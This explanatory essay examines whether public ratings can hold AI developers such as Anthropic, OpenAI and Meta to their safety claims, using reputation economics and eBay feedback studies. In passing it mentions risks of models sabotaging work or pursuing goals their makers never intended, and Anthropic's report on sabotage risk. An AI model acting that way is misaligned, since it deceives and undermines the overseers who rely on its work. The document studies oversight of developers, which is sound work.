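# Public ratings of AI developers' safety claims: can reputation hold companies to what they say?

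## What AI developers claim about safety, and what a rating of those claims is

The companies that train the most capable AI systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, regularly report how their models did on tests for dangerous abilities, describe their precautions, and say what they will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. California, New York and the European Union now require some of these publications, but companies still make many safety claims voluntarily. The people who rely on these claims (customers, legislators, job applicants) can rarely look inside the company to check them. Third-party ratings are one proposed remedy. A body that is neither the developer nor its customer publishes comparable judgements of several companies, so a company that breaks its word has something to lose. Economists call this a reputation mechanism, in which a public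 record of past conduct lets others reward or punish it in later dealings.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4 (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that a model would cross this threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, the company would have had to publish a written case for how it had contained the risk of models pursuing goals their makers never intended.

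It would have been hard for an outsider to show that this claim was false. Anyone can pay for access to the public model and set it research tasks, but the threshold was defined by a job inside Anthropic, and only people there know what the job involves. Anthropic conceded that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on those assessments alone. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy and dropped the threshold, so a critic who had just started building a test would have had no current threshold to test against.

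### Results, practices, promises and positions

Safety claims differ in what would show them to be false, and in how long one has to wait.

A result is a statement of how a model did on a test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes one from OpenAI: versions of its deep research model without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Someone can refute a result by running the same test on the same model and getting a different answer, which can happen within weeks of a release if the tester has both. For dangerous abilities the tester usually has neither, since customers never receive the version without safeguards. An accurately reported score can also mislead if the company did not try hard to draw out the ability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its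 evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a serious underestimate was unlikely. Readers could not have detected these omissions from the scores alone.

Practices are a company's routines, such as who tests a model, when, and with what access. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy on 24 February, it wrote that it was already piloting outside review of its risk assessments. The people involved hold the evidence against a claim like this, perhaps a reviewer who never got the documents or an employee who saw a test skipped. That evidence may come out the next day or never. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. The public knows this because Anthropic published it. The lapse was trivial, but outsiders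 would also have depended on Anthropic to learn of a serious one.

Some safety claims are promises about future conduct. METR found in December 2025 that eight of twelve published company policies set conditions for halting a model's development and nine set conditions for halting its release. Meta's wording was among the plainest. If it assessed a model as having reached its critical risk threshold and could not mitigate the risk, it said, "we will stop development". This promise cannot be tested until a model reaches the threshold, which may take years, and Meta has a large say in whether it is ever tested because Meta makes the assessment. METR's count is also out of date, because by July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gives letter grades to nine companies, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or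 voided their pledges to pause.

The last kind of claim is a position, a statement of what a company wants from others, above all from governments. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that effective government engagement on AI safety was "both necessary and achievable". An experiment can't refute a position, but conduct that conflicts with it counts as evidence against it, such as lobbying against the kind of law the company says it favours. That evidence tends to appear only once there is a bill to lobby on, and even then it is arguable, because a company can want regulation and dislike a particular bill in good faith. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought there was a real gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI between reassuring public messages and the companies' commercial conduct and legislative stance. Williams and Freund make a milder criticism of Anthropic. It argues that no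 company can solve the problem alone, so they think it should be pressing harder for stronger rules than it seems to be.

### Who judges, on what evidence, and who sees the answer

"Rating", "review" and "audit" often pass for synonyms. They differ enough that a company can truthfully advertise one while readers imagine another.

| | Who judges | On what evidence | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
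| Self-assessment | The company | Everything it has | Whomever the company chooses; the public often gets an edited version |
| User review | A customer | The customer's own use of the product | Anyone who reads the review |
| Rating | An outside body that compares several companies | Mostly public documents, sometimes a questionnaire | The public |
| Audit | An outsider, usually one the company hires | Non-public records, systems and staff | The company, and others if the terms allow |
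| Certification | A recognised outsider | Whatever a written standard calls for | The public sees that the company passed, seldom why |

User reviews are very useful in online shopping, but they provide little evidence about AI developers' safety claims. Someone can use a chatbot daily for years and learn nothing about whether it would help a rare malicious user make a weapon. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, and the safety of an AI model is close to a pure example.

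Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, provides for both self-assessment and audit. The self-assessment is a Risk Report, which the company publishes in redacted form every three to six months. Staff write it, and the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy approve it. The policy also provides for "external review", which on the definitions above is an audit. Outside experts get the report with almost nothing blacked out, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic has to commission this review only when a model can compress two years of AI progress into one and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trustees decide whether the redactions are that heavy. Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed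 its main procedures. This check does not cover outcomes, and version 3.0 does not commit Anthropic to publishing it.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up a little control when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, request an external review and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund's phrase for the interim, that the company is "grading its own homework", still seems fair. The arrangement falls well short of the recommendations to California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Under the motto "trust but verify", the report recommended, among other things, robust ways to check safety claims independently.

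### Good conduct and true statements

A safety rating measures whether a company's conduct is good, and an honesty rating measures whether its statements are true. A company can score well on one and poorly on the other.

Mistral, the French developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, with a failing grade. The reviewers urged it to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Mistral objected in a statement to Axios, reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its models are open for customers to modify, so customers decide how to deploy them and which safety controls to build in. That description can be true even if the approach is a poor way to handle dangerous technology. Mistral has promised little, so there are few promises it could be caught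 breaking. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but the accompanying recommendations included one to "restore credibility of commitments".

A company that says nothing therefore gets a perfect score if the rating covers only honesty. If it covers only safety, a company with good laboratories can overstate what they do and still rank first. The index is mainly a safety rating that includes some findings about honesty, and its overall grade doesn't show how much of it reflects broken or inflated claims. Anyone who wants to know whether reputation makes companies keep their word needs the honesty findings reported separately.

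### Is a pledge withdrawn in public a broken claim?

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is a hard case for any honesty rating. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to stop training more powerful models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment but kept the protections already in place. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise, the more demanding safeguards are recommendations to the whole industry.

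Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. The thresholds had proved less clear than it expected. In biology, its models passed the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to put in place the safeguards Anthropic had outlined for later models. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that an executive told the magazine TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

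Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that matters more for ratings. He thinks the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed the line would have meant a pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of it. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a promise with serious consequences for the company, the kind that ought to count most, gave it a motive to skew its results. He also points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

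Most of the critics do not say that Anthropic should have paused. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but still calls it a broken promise because people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the company and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to hard regulation.

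Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, conceded more. He said the company's tone and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and that this "merits criticism".

Part of the dispute is about an escape clause in the second version of the policy. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund infer that the pledge was conditional from the start. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it, because they think an honest retreat is better than a promise nobody will keep. By their account, the old text had Anthropic start with strict safeguards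 and allowed it to relax them if others were lax. Under the new text, it starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge before it came due. The company had not found that any model met the condition, though that is weaker evidence than it sounds because Anthropic made the judgement itself. Its claim that the policy was binding did turn out to be false. Employees made that claim, others acted on it, and Thomas and Karnofsky both concede that Anthropic gave that impression. An honesty rating needs a category between "kept" and "broken" for withdrawn promises, recording the date, the notice given and the reasons. Counting every withdrawal as a breach would teach companies to break promises quietly or make none, while ignoring withdrawals would let them drop a promise as soon as it became burdensome. Keeping these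 records would take considerable work, since the changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions after 3.0.

### Six conditions

To Karnofsky, the outcry over the rewrite shows how hard it has become for a company to correct a mistaken policy. To Mowshowitz, the prospect of such an outcry was the enforcement mechanism. Anger disciplines a company only if it costs the company something, though, and a good deal has to go right first. For public ratings to hold AI developers to their safety claims, all of the following must be true:

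1. Someone can find out that the claim is false, and early enough for it to matter.
2. A rater whom others have reason to believe checks the claim.
3. People who know the facts, such as employees and outside testers, take part.
4. They can do so without the company punishing them for it.
5. An audience that the company depends on learns of the result and acts on it.
6. The company loses more by this than it gained by breaking the claim.

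## When the prospect of a bad reputation makes a company keep its word

A company will keep a promise if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it would. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this happens between strangers who can't go to court, and their simplest example is an online sale.

The buyer in such a sale faces two problems. The seller may know something about the goods that the buyer does not, as when someone renting out a flat doesn't mention that the boiler is broken. Economists call this hidden information. The seller may also do something the buyer cannot see, such as skipping the cleaning between guests, which is called hidden action, or moral hazard. People who rely on AI developers face both problems. They do not know how dangerous a model is, and they cannot see whether staff ran the tests the company describes.

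### One sale, then two

In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, Tadelis models both problems in one simple game. A buyer values an item at $25 and the price is $15. Shipping costs the seller $5, so an honest sale leaves each of them $10 better off. The buyer has to pay first. An honest seller always ships the item. An opportunist cares only about money, so if this is his only sale, he keeps the $15 and ships nothing. The buyer can't tell which type of seller she faces and knows only the probability p that the seller is honest.

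If the buyer trusts the seller, she gains $10 with probability p and loses $15 with probability 1 − p. The risk is worth taking if 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 0.6. If p is lower, she stays away, and honest sellers lose her business too.

Now suppose the same two people can trade again a month later. The opportunist values a dollar next month at d dollars today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If he cheats at once, he gets $15 and no second sale. If he ships the item, he earns $10, the buyer takes him for honest, and next month he cheats her out of $15. He therefore ships the item in the first month if 10 + 15d is at least 15, that is, if d is at least one third, because the $15 he can steal later is then worth at least the $5 he gives up now.

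The buyer does better too, because she can refuse a second sale if the first goes badly. In the worst case, every opportunist cheats immediately. An honest seller is worth 10 + 10d to her instead of 10, so she should take the risk if p is at least 15/(25 + 10d). That is about 0.6 if she barely cares about next month and about 0.43 (3/7) if she is very patient. More sales lower the threshold further.

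Reputation can keep a seller honest even if the same buyer never comes back. If later buyers can see how earlier ones fared, a seller that cheats one buyer loses the business of all the rest. This explains why a public record might work, but we need data from online marketplaces to tell how strongly real sellers respond.

### What the company weighs

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) gave the general condition that a firm keeps its word if the present value of the future profits it would lose by cheating exceeds what it would gain. For a safety claim, let G be the one-off gain from breaking it, R the profit per period that depends on the company's good name, and q the chance that someone discovers the breach and publishes it.

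From the next period on, the good name is worth dR + d²R + d³R and so on, which adds up to dR/(1 − d). A breach forfeits that sum with probability q, so the company keeps its word if

G ≤ q × dR/(1 − d).

If G = 100, R = 20 and d = 0.9, the good name is worth 0.9 × 20/0.1 = 180, and the company stays honest only if q exceeds about 0.56. If d falls to 0.8, the good name is worth 80, less than the gain from cheating, so the company breaks its word even if exposure is certain.

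A rating can raise q, the chance of exposure, by finding breaches, and it can raise R if its readers care about those breaches. When d is 0.9, raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to make a cheating company honest. When d is 0.8, the same increase is enough only if R also more than doubles, to about 42.

The formula assumes that exposure comes before the next period and that the lost profit never returns, and both assumptions make reputation look more effective. If exposure is certain but comes six periods later, the 180 in lost profit shrinks to about 96, and cheating becomes profitable again. This is a serious problem for promises that nobody can test for years.

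Klein and Leffler also point out that a firm selling at cost loses nothing when its customers leave, so good conduct generally requires a price above the competitive one. They treat investment in a brand as a sign of likely good conduct, because a firm that cheats loses that investment. An AI developer that recruits and sells on its safety record has made such an investment, unlike a rival that has promised little.

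The company also has some control over q, which complicates the case for harsh penalties. A higher R gives the company more to lose from exposure, but also more reason to make sure that nobody, including its own evaluators, finds an unwelcome result. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic under the old pause pledge.

### A judge with a record and no police

Strangers need some way of learning about each other's past. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) studied this in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, using a model inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant places made promises to people they might never meet again.

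In the model, each trader profits from cheating an honest partner, but both do better when both are honest than when both cheat. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, traders can stay honest even if no two of them meet twice, because the next trader punishes anyone who cheated. If they don't know this and have a new partner every time, they all cheat in every trade.

The model then adds a judge who keeps a record. Before a deal, a trader can pay to ask whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. A trader who is cheated can complain to the judge, at a further cost, but only if he made that inquiry before the deal. The judge can award damages but cannot collect them. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and from then on nobody deals honestly with the cheat.

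Checking on a partner helps the whole community, but a trader would be tempted to skip it to save the fee. Because only those who inquired may complain, he checks to protect himself. The damages must be large enough to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but small enough that a cheat would rather pay than lose his place in the market.

Milgrom and colleagues derive a condition of the same form as the one above, with d/(1 − d) multiplying the profit from honest trade after the cost of inquiries. It can be met under surprisingly bad conditions. In one of their examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, inquiries take a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any settlement is lost before it reaches the cheated trader. Traders still stay honest if d is at least 0.9.

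Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, is struck by how little the traders need to know. They learn only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, and he can clear his name by paying it. A rater of AI developers could copy both features by keeping a short list of broken claims that the company has not put right, and removing each one once it has.

Two parts of the design are harder to copy. The merchant who complains has lost money and expects to get some back, whereas a false safety claim often has no identifiable victim, and whoever reports it collects nothing. The judge may also be corrupt. In the model, he has a reason not to extort bribes from honest traders because they would stop paying him for inquiries. The paper does not solve what it describes as the most difficult problem, which is stopping him from taking money from a guilty trader to hide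 a judgment. A rater who takes money from the companies it rates is in much the same position.

The history behind the model is also disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran a four-tier system of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, Milgrom and colleagues' paper shows that a record could sustain honest trade without force, but gives no good evidence that one did so at Champagne. Even Milgrom and colleagues held that states eventually took over enforcement, and they thought the main gain was that traders no longer had to pay to keep track of one another.

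### Last chances and noisy signals

In Tadelis's game the opportunist always cheats in the second month, because nothing comes after it. This is the last-period problem. If the buyer knew for certain that he was an opportunist, he would cheat in every earlier sale too. He will cheat in the last sale whatever happens, so behaving well in the one before earns him nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each sale back to the first. Her hope that he might be honest gives him a reason to pretend.

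*The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) describes how online sellers can build a good reputation, profit from it by cheating, then abandon it and return under a new name. A company that trains leading AI models can hardly do that, but it can still run out of money or be sold. Tadelis notes that the value of a business depends on its past performance, so an owner who plans to sell has a reason to protect its reputation. A manager who expects to leave before the truth comes out may have much less reason to do so.

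Reputations can also wear out when the dealings have no fixed end. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, modeled a player who deals with a long series of others, each of whom sees only a noisy public signal of what the player did. The player may be someone who behaves well by nature or someone who does so only when it pays.

Suppose, for illustration, that bad news appears in 10% of periods about a careful company and in 30% of periods about one that cuts corners. After one piece of bad news, observers who were 50% confident that the company is careful will drop to 25%, while those who were 99% confident will drop only to 97%. A company with a nearly perfect reputation can therefore cut corners repeatedly with little damage each time. Over time the bad news accumulates, and Cripps and colleagues prove that observers almost surely learn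 which type of player they are facing. Reputation can still discipline a player early on, but it cannot permanently sustain conduct that the player would abandon if everyone knew its true character.

The proof depends on observers seeing actions imperfectly. If they see every action perfectly, a single lapse reveals the player's character and can bring immediate punishment, so a good reputation can last. Raters therefore have reason to publish each verified breach separately, since an overall grade can hide a single lapse. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing uncertainty about the player's character. AI developers probably meet that condition, since their leaders, owners and safety policies all change.

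### How AI developers differ from sellers

In the trade game the victim is the buyer, but if an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Pollution is a similar case, and Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) measured polluters' losses in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. A summary of the study by the investor Mirova, under the same title, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and an average fall in share value of 1.69% at the first press reports. Karpoff and colleagues found that the losses in market value were about as large as the legal penalties, so the law was the main discipline on polluters, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation.

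By contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* uses a similar method and estimates that companies caught falsifying their accounts lose more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. Investors, customers and suppliers deal with these companies directly, and they change their terms when they learn of the lie.

It is unclear which of these cases an AI developer's false safety claim resembles. The harm falls on strangers, as with pollution, but the claim may also deceive customers, investors and recruits, as false accounts do. The comparison with false accounts seems right only if those people would have acted differently had they known the truth. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft its letters may not care much whether the developer tested the chatbot's ability to help someone make biological weapons. If so, R is small for the claims that matter most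 to the public.

Legal penalties can make up some of the shortfall. In the example with d at 0.8, the good name was worth 80, too little to deter a breach that gained 100. With an added fine worth 50 today, the company keeps its word if the chance of exposure is at least 0.77. A rater who finds breaches would then be useful even if only a regulator read the rating.

Competition between developers weakens the incentive to keep promises in two ways. It raises G, because a company that delays a model to honour a promise may lose the lead. It also shortens the time over which a good reputation is likely to matter. Suppose that in each period there is a one-in-nine chance that today's reputation stops mattering, perhaps because a rival has gained a lead too large to close. This alone cuts the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8, the point at which no rating could keep the example company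 honest.

On the other hand, if rival models are close substitutes, a customer who loses trust in one company can easily move to another, which raises R. But close substitutes also tend to push prices down towards cost, and then, by Klein and Leffler's argument, there is less profit to lose. Theory alone does not settle which effect is larger. A stronger counterargument is that part of G comes from the fear that competitors are breaking their own promises. A rating that covers all the leading companies, and hurts any company caught breaking its promises, makes honesty less of a disadvantage for each of them.

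Reputation is less effective against catastrophes. A company can be punished only if it and its audience are both still around afterwards, and even then it can lose no more than it is worth, however great the damage. The deterrent is also weaker when disasters are rare. If skipping a precaution leads to disaster once in a thousand periods, and only a disaster reveals the breach, q is 0.001. The expected loss in the example is then 0.18, against a gain of 100.

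A rater can partly avoid this problem by checking precautions instead of waiting for accidents. Someone with access to the records can find out this month whether staff ran a promised test, and a 60% chance of catching a skipped test raises the expected loss back to 108. The check still would not show whether the test was any good.

Some promises concern events that have not happened yet, such as Meta's conditional pledge to stop development. Nobody can observe whether the company will keep that promise, but anyone with access can observe whether it keeps smaller ones, such as publishing reports on schedule, running evaluations when it said it would, and giving outside reviewers the documents it offered them. Suppose a trustworthy company always keeps these smaller promises and an opportunistic one keeps each with probability 0.9. After twenty kept promises, an observer who began with even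 odds should be about 89% confident that the company is trustworthy.

The 0.9 is the weak point. If small promises cost almost nothing to keep, an opportunist will keep all of them, and seeing them kept should leave the observer's estimate at 50%. Tadelis's seller honoured the first sale because he meant to cheat on the second. If the second sale had been worth $150 to him instead of $15, he would have honoured the first even if he valued a dollar next month at only four cents today. Likewise, the more a company stands to gain from breaking its largest promise, the more reason it has to keep all its promises until then.

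Broken small promises are much better evidence of how a company will act under pressure than kept ones. A company that won't make a small sacrifice to keep its word is unlikely to make a huge one. Kept promises are more useful evidence when keeping them hurt the company. If a company held back a release for a month because a model failed a test, that is better evidence about whether it would pause in the future than any number of reports published on time.

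## What public feedback changed in online marketplaces

Like the buyer in Tadelis's game, buyers on the auction site eBay usually pay a stranger before they see the goods. Since the 1990s eBay has published a record of how each seller treated earlier buyers. Because this record and the prices each seller gets are both public, economists have been able to measure how much a good reputation is worth there. In one study they also checked whether sellers with good reputations told the truth.

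### How eBay's record works

On eBay, only the buyer and seller in a completed sale can rate it. The buyer has sixty days to rate the seller positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment, and the seller can reply. Sellers used to rate buyers the same way, but eBay stopped them from giving bad ratings because buyers feared retaliation.

eBay computes two figures from the ratings. The feedback score is the number of people who left positive ratings minus the number who left negative ones. The percentage positive, which eBay added to its listings in 2003, ignores neutral ratings. Suppose a seller has sold to 800 different people, of whom 500 left a positive rating, 20 a neutral one and 5 a negative one, while 275 left nothing. The score is 495 and the percentage positive is 500/505, or 99%. The 275 silent buyers don't affect either figure.

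Buyers see both figures next to the seller's name before they bid. If they click, they get a breakdown by period and the comments, newest first. A new seller starts at zero, and so does a seller who abandons a bad record by registering again.

### What a good name is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised experiment on the effect of a seller's reputation. John Swanson, a member of the team, dealt in vintage postcards and had a feedback score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He paired closely matched lots and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under one of seven new accounts. He gave the same service from every account, and buyers could not tell that they were all his.

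Across 198 pairs of lots, the established account sold 63% and the new accounts sold 56%. The team estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a $15 lot. The result was barely statistically significant, and regular customers may explain part of it. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 17% of bidders on the established account's lots and 11% on the new accounts' lots.

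In a second experiment, the team planted one or two negative ratings on some of the new accounts and compared them with clean accounts over 35 more pairs. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and the clean ones sold 16, with no sign of a difference in price. Buyers had good reason to care about negative ratings. On one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier complaint received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their sales, while those with one earlier complaint received one on 2.5%.

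Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never opened the comments and looked only at the overall score, which hardly differed between the accounts. In another study they cite, the share of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay put the percentage on the listing page. Their own sample was small, though, and one account received its two bad marks within a minute of each other from users with no history, which may have looked suspicious to anyone who did open the comments.

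Negative ratings seem to matter much more to established sellers. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed individual sellers over time and found that after the first negative rating, a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave the site, and they received more complaints than usual just before leaving, as one would expect of sellers with no future sales to protect.

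This was not an experiment, so the fall in sales may have other causes. For example, a seller who starts shipping late will lose customers and attract a complaint at about the same time. Later complaints may arrive faster because sellers stop trying after the first one, but Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, offer evidence that buyers change too. They studied negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and later withdrew. While such a rating was on display, later buyers were about four percentage points more likely to leave any rating, and the share of ratings that were negative rose from about 3.0% to 4.5%.

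*Seller Reputation* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2014) concludes that word of mouth helps trade, but less than a central feedback record does. The paper studied 125,135 sellers on Eachnet, a Chinese auction site that opened in 1999 and introduced feedback in 2001. Before the feedback system, sellers with a long run of successful sales already had more repeat business and reached buyers in more regions. Once strangers could see what only past customers had known, these sellers' advantage in repeat business shrank and their advantage in reaching new markets grew. Other things may also have changed on the site over the same period, and Eachnet's traders took less risk than eBay's buyers because they exchanged goods and money in person.

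### Baseball cards and empty claims

Those studies show that buyers reward a good record, but not whether the sellers deserved it. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, tested this by buying the goods and sending them to an expert.

They chose baseball cards because a card's value depends heavily on its condition, which is hard to judge from a photograph. Collectors grade condition out of ten. For $6 to $20, a professional grading service will examine a card and seal it in a tamper-evident case with a serial number that anyone can look up online. Sellers of ungraded cards could claim any grade they liked.

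Jin and Kato first watched 1,124 auctions of five well-known cards between April and December 2001. Of these cards, 372 were ungraded, and sellers claimed a grade of 9 or 10 for 148 of them. Many of these claims were hard to believe. A Ken Griffey Jr. card that graders had given a 10 sold for about $1,450, while ungraded copies whose sellers claimed a 10 sold for $94 on average. A seller who believed he had a 10 would have paid the $20 to have it graded. Buyers still paid more for cards with high claims. Other things being equal, a claimed 9 raised the price by about 33% over a card with a lower claim, and a claimed 10 raised it by about 51%. A better seller rating made a sale more likely but did not raise the price.

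That winter they bought ungraded cards. Each week they bid on the copy with the highest claimed grade and on one with a middling claim, and they sent what arrived to a grading service. They analysed 100 purchases. Nine of the 53 cards with the highest claims never arrived or were counterfeit, compared with two of the 47 with middling claims. Among the genuine cards, the average grade was 7.3 for those with the highest claims and 7.4 for the others. Sellers had claimed a 9 or a 10 for 66 of the 100 cards, but the graders gave only one card a 9 and none a 10.

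eBay's ratings did help buyers to avoid fraud. Sellers who sent nothing or sent a fake had a typical score of about 45, against about 200 for the rest, and sellers who claimed a 9 or 10 also had lower scores than those who claimed less. But if a genuine card arrived, the seller's rating gave no clue to its condition.

Jin and Kato concluded that some buyers paid more for cards with claimed 10s because they did not know how little the claims meant. To test whether buyers were instead gambling on a small chance of a very valuable card, they compared two ways of spending $1,450: on one card that graders had already given a 10, or on a batch of ungraded cards with claimed 10s. Given the quality they had found, the batch would have been worth the money only if the risk of fraud were less than zero, which is impossible. The buyers of cards with claimed 10s also tended to be less experienced, though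 the data on this are noisy.

Jin and Kato think experienced sellers avoided such claims mainly because complaints would hurt their later sales, as the theory of reputation predicts. Reputation was weaker at restraining sellers who did not plan to stay. One of them completed seven auctions honestly, then waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the details of what he had sold. Buyers could still see his good rating, but not that he had earned it on low-value sales. Then 25 of his next 27 auctions were frauds, all within a week, and he abandoned the account.

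The market as a whole still worked fairly well. By Jin and Kato's figures, about 3% of all online sales of these cards ended in a fake or no delivery, assuming no fraud in graded cards. Ratings were not the only reason, since eBay also refunded up to $200, less a $25 fee, for goods that never arrived, and later introduced a programme to identify and remove high-risk sellers. Luca's *Designing Online Marketplaces* lists other tools platforms can use, including background checks, insurance and clear rules on who pays when something goes wrong.

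### Seventeen ratings

If buyers rate what they experienced, ratings can expose a bad seller quickly. Hui and colleagues modeled sellers as either high or low quality and buyers' experiences as either good or bad, with good ones more common at high-quality sellers. In the model, buyers are more likely to leave a rating when a sale has changed their mind about the seller, and less likely to report bad news than good. The team set the model's parameters using eBay data and a survey of online shoppers. In simulations, someone reading the ratings could tell a good seller from a bad one with more than 95% accuracy after 25 sales, when the seller had about 17 ratings.

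A hypothetical example shows why so few reports are enough. Suppose buyers have a good experience with 90% of sales by high-quality sellers and 60% of sales by low-quality ones. A good report then multiplies the odds that the seller is high-quality by 1.5, and a bad one divides them by 4. If the odds start out even, 15 good reports and 2 bad ones raise the probability that the seller is high-quality to about 96%. A single good report raises it only to 60%.

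This works because each report is a separate piece of evidence. If 17 people read the same document and reported on it, the reader would learn little more from all their reports than from one. The arithmetic also holds only if the seller's quality stays the same while the ratings build up.

### From eBay to frontier AI

| | eBay | Developers of the leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to rate | 141,138 sellers made their first listing in March 2011 alone | Nine in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index |
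| Independent ratings | Buyers rated 62% of those sellers' 3.4 million sales in the first year | A small number of outside assessments, drawing mostly on the same public documents |
| Did the rater experience the outcome? | Yes | Seldom, for safety |
| Is the quality a credence good? | Delivery is not; the condition of a card partly is | Largely, for dangerous abilities and precautions |
| Delay before a failure shows | Buyers left ratings about 13 days after the sale on average | Weeks for a misreported test, years for a conditional promise, and possibly never |
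| Can a platform exclude the offender? | Yes, though the offender may return under a new name | No single platform stands between developers and their customers |

The eBay figures come from Hui and colleagues.

As the row on credence goods describes, buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them, which explains most of what Jin and Kato found. An eBay buyer always knows whether a parcel came, so a seller's rating was a good guide to whether the next one would come. But few buyers could tell a card graded 7 from one graded 8 without a magnifying glass, so most of their comments were about whether the sale had gone smoothly.

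Customers of an AI developer can likewise see whether a model writes decent code, but not whether the company ran all the tests it said it ran. Their opinions will therefore be a good guide to how useful a model is, but may also make the company look trustworthy on matters they have never observed. eBay's fraudster similarly used a good record on small sales to look trustworthy.

The finding that applies most directly to AI is that buyers will pay for claims they cannot check. If it holds there, a developer may gain customers and recruits by making strong safety claims, whether or not they are true, and a rating that customers use to judge the product will do little to stop this. Companies that buy AI for thousands of staff are presumably harder to fool than a novice card collector. But they also have less reason to care whether the safety claims are true, because the harm would mostly fall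 on other people, whereas the collector wanted a good card.

Many people will probably see a company's grade and never open the report, just as eBay's buyers apparently did not read the comments. A separate list of broken promises inside the report will therefore do little to damage a company's reputation unless the rater also shows the breaches next to the grade.

Cabral and Hortacsu's finding that the first complaint causes most of the harm to a seller is harder to apply to AI developers. It suggests that a developer with a clean record has much to lose by breaking a promise, and that one that has already broken several has little reason to avoid breaking another. But eBay buyers could choose among many other sellers with clean records, while a customer who wants one of the most capable models has only a few choices and may find that none of their developers has a clean record.

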